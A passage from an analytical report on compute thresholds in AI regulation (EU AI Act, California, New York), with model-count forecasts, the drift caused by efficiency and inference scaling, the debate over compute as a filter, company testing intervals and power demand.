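| 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| 10^28 | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) | 3 (0–8) |

They built the forecast in four steps:

1. They projected all the compute used for AI, with median growth of 4.1 times a year.
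2. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. They assumed that the year's largest model takes between 5% and 50% of that training compute.
4. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023, in which models ten times as large received about ten times as much compute in total.

They then ran the simulation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

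The growth rate is Kumar and Manning's weakest input. They take a weighted average of 6.3 times a year, from Epoch AI's database, and 3.4 times a year, from Dean, giving Dean's figure three times the weight. But in Dean's published forecast, 3.4 is the growth rate of the leading company, which grows faster than its rivals, and Kumar and Manning apply it to the whole industry. The world's AI computing capacity has recently grown about 2.6 times a year.

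This error matters less than one would expect. Their medians imply that developers release about 15 models a year for each factor of ten in size, counting down from the largest. There are about 7 within a factor of three of the largest model, 15 within a factor of 10 and 22 within a factor of 30. So, approximately,

new models above a threshold in a year ≈ 15 × log10(largest run ÷ threshold)

The growth rate enters only through a logarithm. Starting from their median of 45 models at the end of 2025, 22 of them released that year, the formula gives:

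| Annual growth of the largest run | Growth of the largest run from 2025 to 2028 | Models above 10^25 by the end of 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 times | 16 times | 147 |
| 4.1 times | 69 times | 166 |
| 5 times | 125 times | 174 |
| 10 times | 1,000 times | 201 |

Raising the growth rate from 2.5 to 10 makes the largest run 64 times as big but increases the number of models by only about a third. The number of developers working near the frontier affects that number much more. Kumar and Manning give an interval of 7 to 35 for the number of models released in 2028 that are within a factor of ten of the largest. A regulator planning its staff should probably worry more about that range than about the compute multiplier.

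The count of large models fits Kumar and Manning's forecast. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, cites Epoch AI's count of 33 disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP in June 2025, from 12 developers. The midpoint between Kumar and Manning's medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 is 34. This is better evidence than their own check. Their intervals contained every observed count from 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted the model to data from those years.

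There is too little data on models at the 10^26 FLOP threshold to draw a conclusion. Kumar and Manning knew of two such models in April 2025, and developers have disclosed little about their training compute since then.

The EU's workload won't match these numbers exactly. Some models never reach the European market, some specialised image and video models may not count as general-purpose, and a company that modifies another's model may have duties of its own. The database also leaves out less notable models, so the medians are probably low. But the trend is clearly upward. Four models had exceeded 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2023, when negotiators agreed on the Act, and the median forecast is 48 more in 2028 alone.

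### How a fixed threshold drifts

Even if the number of models is manageable, they may stop being the ones the legislators had in mind. At the rates used in earlier sections, three years change the meaning of a 10^26 threshold considerably:

| Component | Annual rate | Change after three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | 5 times | The largest run is 125 times as big |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 times | A capability that took 10^26 FLOP takes 3.7×10^24 |
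| Price-performance | 1.49 times | The amortised chip cost of a 10^26 run falls from $29 million to $9 million |
| Inference-time compute | Varies | No change in the total, because the laws don't count it |

As training becomes more efficient, a given capability can be reached with less compute and may fall below a regulatory threshold. If the compute required halves every eight months, a developer could have matched GPT-4 with less than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by December 2023, when EU negotiators reached their agreement. California's threshold is ten times higher. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that first appears at California's threshold falls below the EU's in about two years. Published estimates of efficiency gains range from 2 to 10 times a year, which would make the delay between one and about three years.

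Whether this is a fault depends on the law's purpose. The EU defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission says in its guidelines that this level isn't fixed. Under that definition, a model that only matches GPT-4 in 2026 shouldn't be covered. California's law is about catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and that help remains just as dangerous when newer models are more capable. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may require another law.

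Cheaper chips have the opposite effect, bringing more developers above the threshold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run at tens of millions of euros, without saying which kind of cost it meant. At the B200 spot prices of spring 2026, renting the chips for such a run would cost about $7 million to $15 million. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic could then halve that cost without lowering the FLOP count, since the EU counts all operations equally, regardless of precision.

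Inference-time compute is the largest omission. A developer can often make up for a tenfold cut in training compute with 10 to 100 times as much inference, so a model trained with 9×10^25 FLOP might perform like one trained well above California's threshold if a customer pays for the extra inference. Ord argued in his essay on inference scaling and governance that this could cause regulation by training compute to fail, because training compute would no longer indicate what a deployed system can do.

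The EU's counting rules address part of this objection. If a company uses a model to generate private training data for the next one, the compute used for that inference counts towards the new model's total, but long reasoning for paying customers doesn't. New York's 2025 text didn't count customer inference either, but it required developers to describe how they would test whether a model could be "executed with increased computational resources" in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendment dropped that wording.

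### First filter or poor proxy

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known defence of compute thresholds in 2024. As Kumar and Manning summarise their argument, training compute correlates with capability and risk and is easier to quantify than other inputs, so it works as a first filter for picking out models that need closer scrutiny. Heim and Koessler didn't think compute alone should determine which safety measures a developer must take.

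Computer scientist Sara Hooker responded to the growing use of thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, and that setting fixed thresholds requires more knowledge than anyone has about which abilities appear at which scale. Smaller models often outperform larger, older ones.

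The two positions are closer than they seem. When a compute threshold serves as a first filter, further scrutiny will clear any harmless models it flags, but won't catch the dangerous models it misses. Hooker's objection is therefore most serious for models below the threshold, and efficiency gains and the use of inference compute put more dangerous models there.

The EU allows exceptions to its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A developer can argue that a model above it isn't among the most advanced, though the developer's duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. California and New York have no such procedure. A model trained with 9×10^25 operations stays outside their laws however capable it is, so those laws depend more on the threshold being set correctly.

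One alternative is to update the threshold regularly. The Commission can change the EU threshold on its own, and the Act mentions algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency as reasons to do so. According to Rijo, the threshold was still 10^25 in October 2026. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold from 2027. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology only makes yearly recommendations to the legislature, with the first due by January 2027. New York's first report with recommended updates is due in 2028. At current growth, the largest training run grows fivefold between yearly reviews.

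Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold that moves with the largest model. If it covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run, it captures a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, so the workload stays roughly constant. However, a single company can raise the threshold for everyone. Before Grok-3, the largest estimated run was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, at 5×10^25 FLOP, which would have put the threshold at 5×10^24. Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6×10^25, which is above the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of its time, released the same month. A regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which developers often keep secret.

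Capability tests measure something much closer to the risk than compute is, but they require a model to test. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that a developer can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Compute meets the first criterion well but the second only moderately, judging by how widely estimates of undisclosed training runs differ.

Rules for companies avoid some of these problems. A company with $500 million in revenue remains covered as a large developer whether its newest model is slightly bigger or smaller than its last. But both states still require it to have trained a model above 10^26 operations. Combining a low compute threshold, tests of the models above it, and heavier duties for large companies seems least sensitive to a wrong multiplier, because a mistake in one part need not decide the outcome.

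### Testing schedules and the power grid

AI companies have also tied their safety testing to growth in compute. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework used a twofold increase and Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework a sixfold one. If effective compute grows by a factor of g a year, a company that tests after every f-fold increase does so every

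12 × ln(f) ÷ ln(g) months

| Testing step | Compute alone (5 times a year) | With efficiency gains (15 times a year) | At METR's main estimate for Anthropic (about 170 times a year) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twofold | 5.2 months | 3.1 months | 1.6 months |
| Fourfold | 10.3 months | 6.1 months | 3.2 months |
| Sixfold | 13.4 months | 7.9 months | 4.2 months |

A company that planned its tests around training compute alone would run them only slightly more than half as often as its policy required. If progress has accelerated as much as METR estimates, a team that expected to test twice a year would have to test almost four times. Anthropic and Google DeepMind partly guarded against this by also setting three-month testing intervals to account for improvements from fine-tuning.

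Electricity planners face longer delays. EPRI forecasts that the largest training run in 2030 will need 4 to 16 GW. A utility that prepares for the wrong end of that range would either build several unneeded large power plants or leave a data centre waiting for its connection. The growth rate matters less over the next two years. Starting from Astra's estimated peak of about 265 MW, training power would reach 1 GW in 15 months if it grew by a factor of 2.9 a year, and in 20 months if it grew by a factor of 2.2. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about 2.1 years to build, so the site for a 1 GW run would already have to be under construction in either case.
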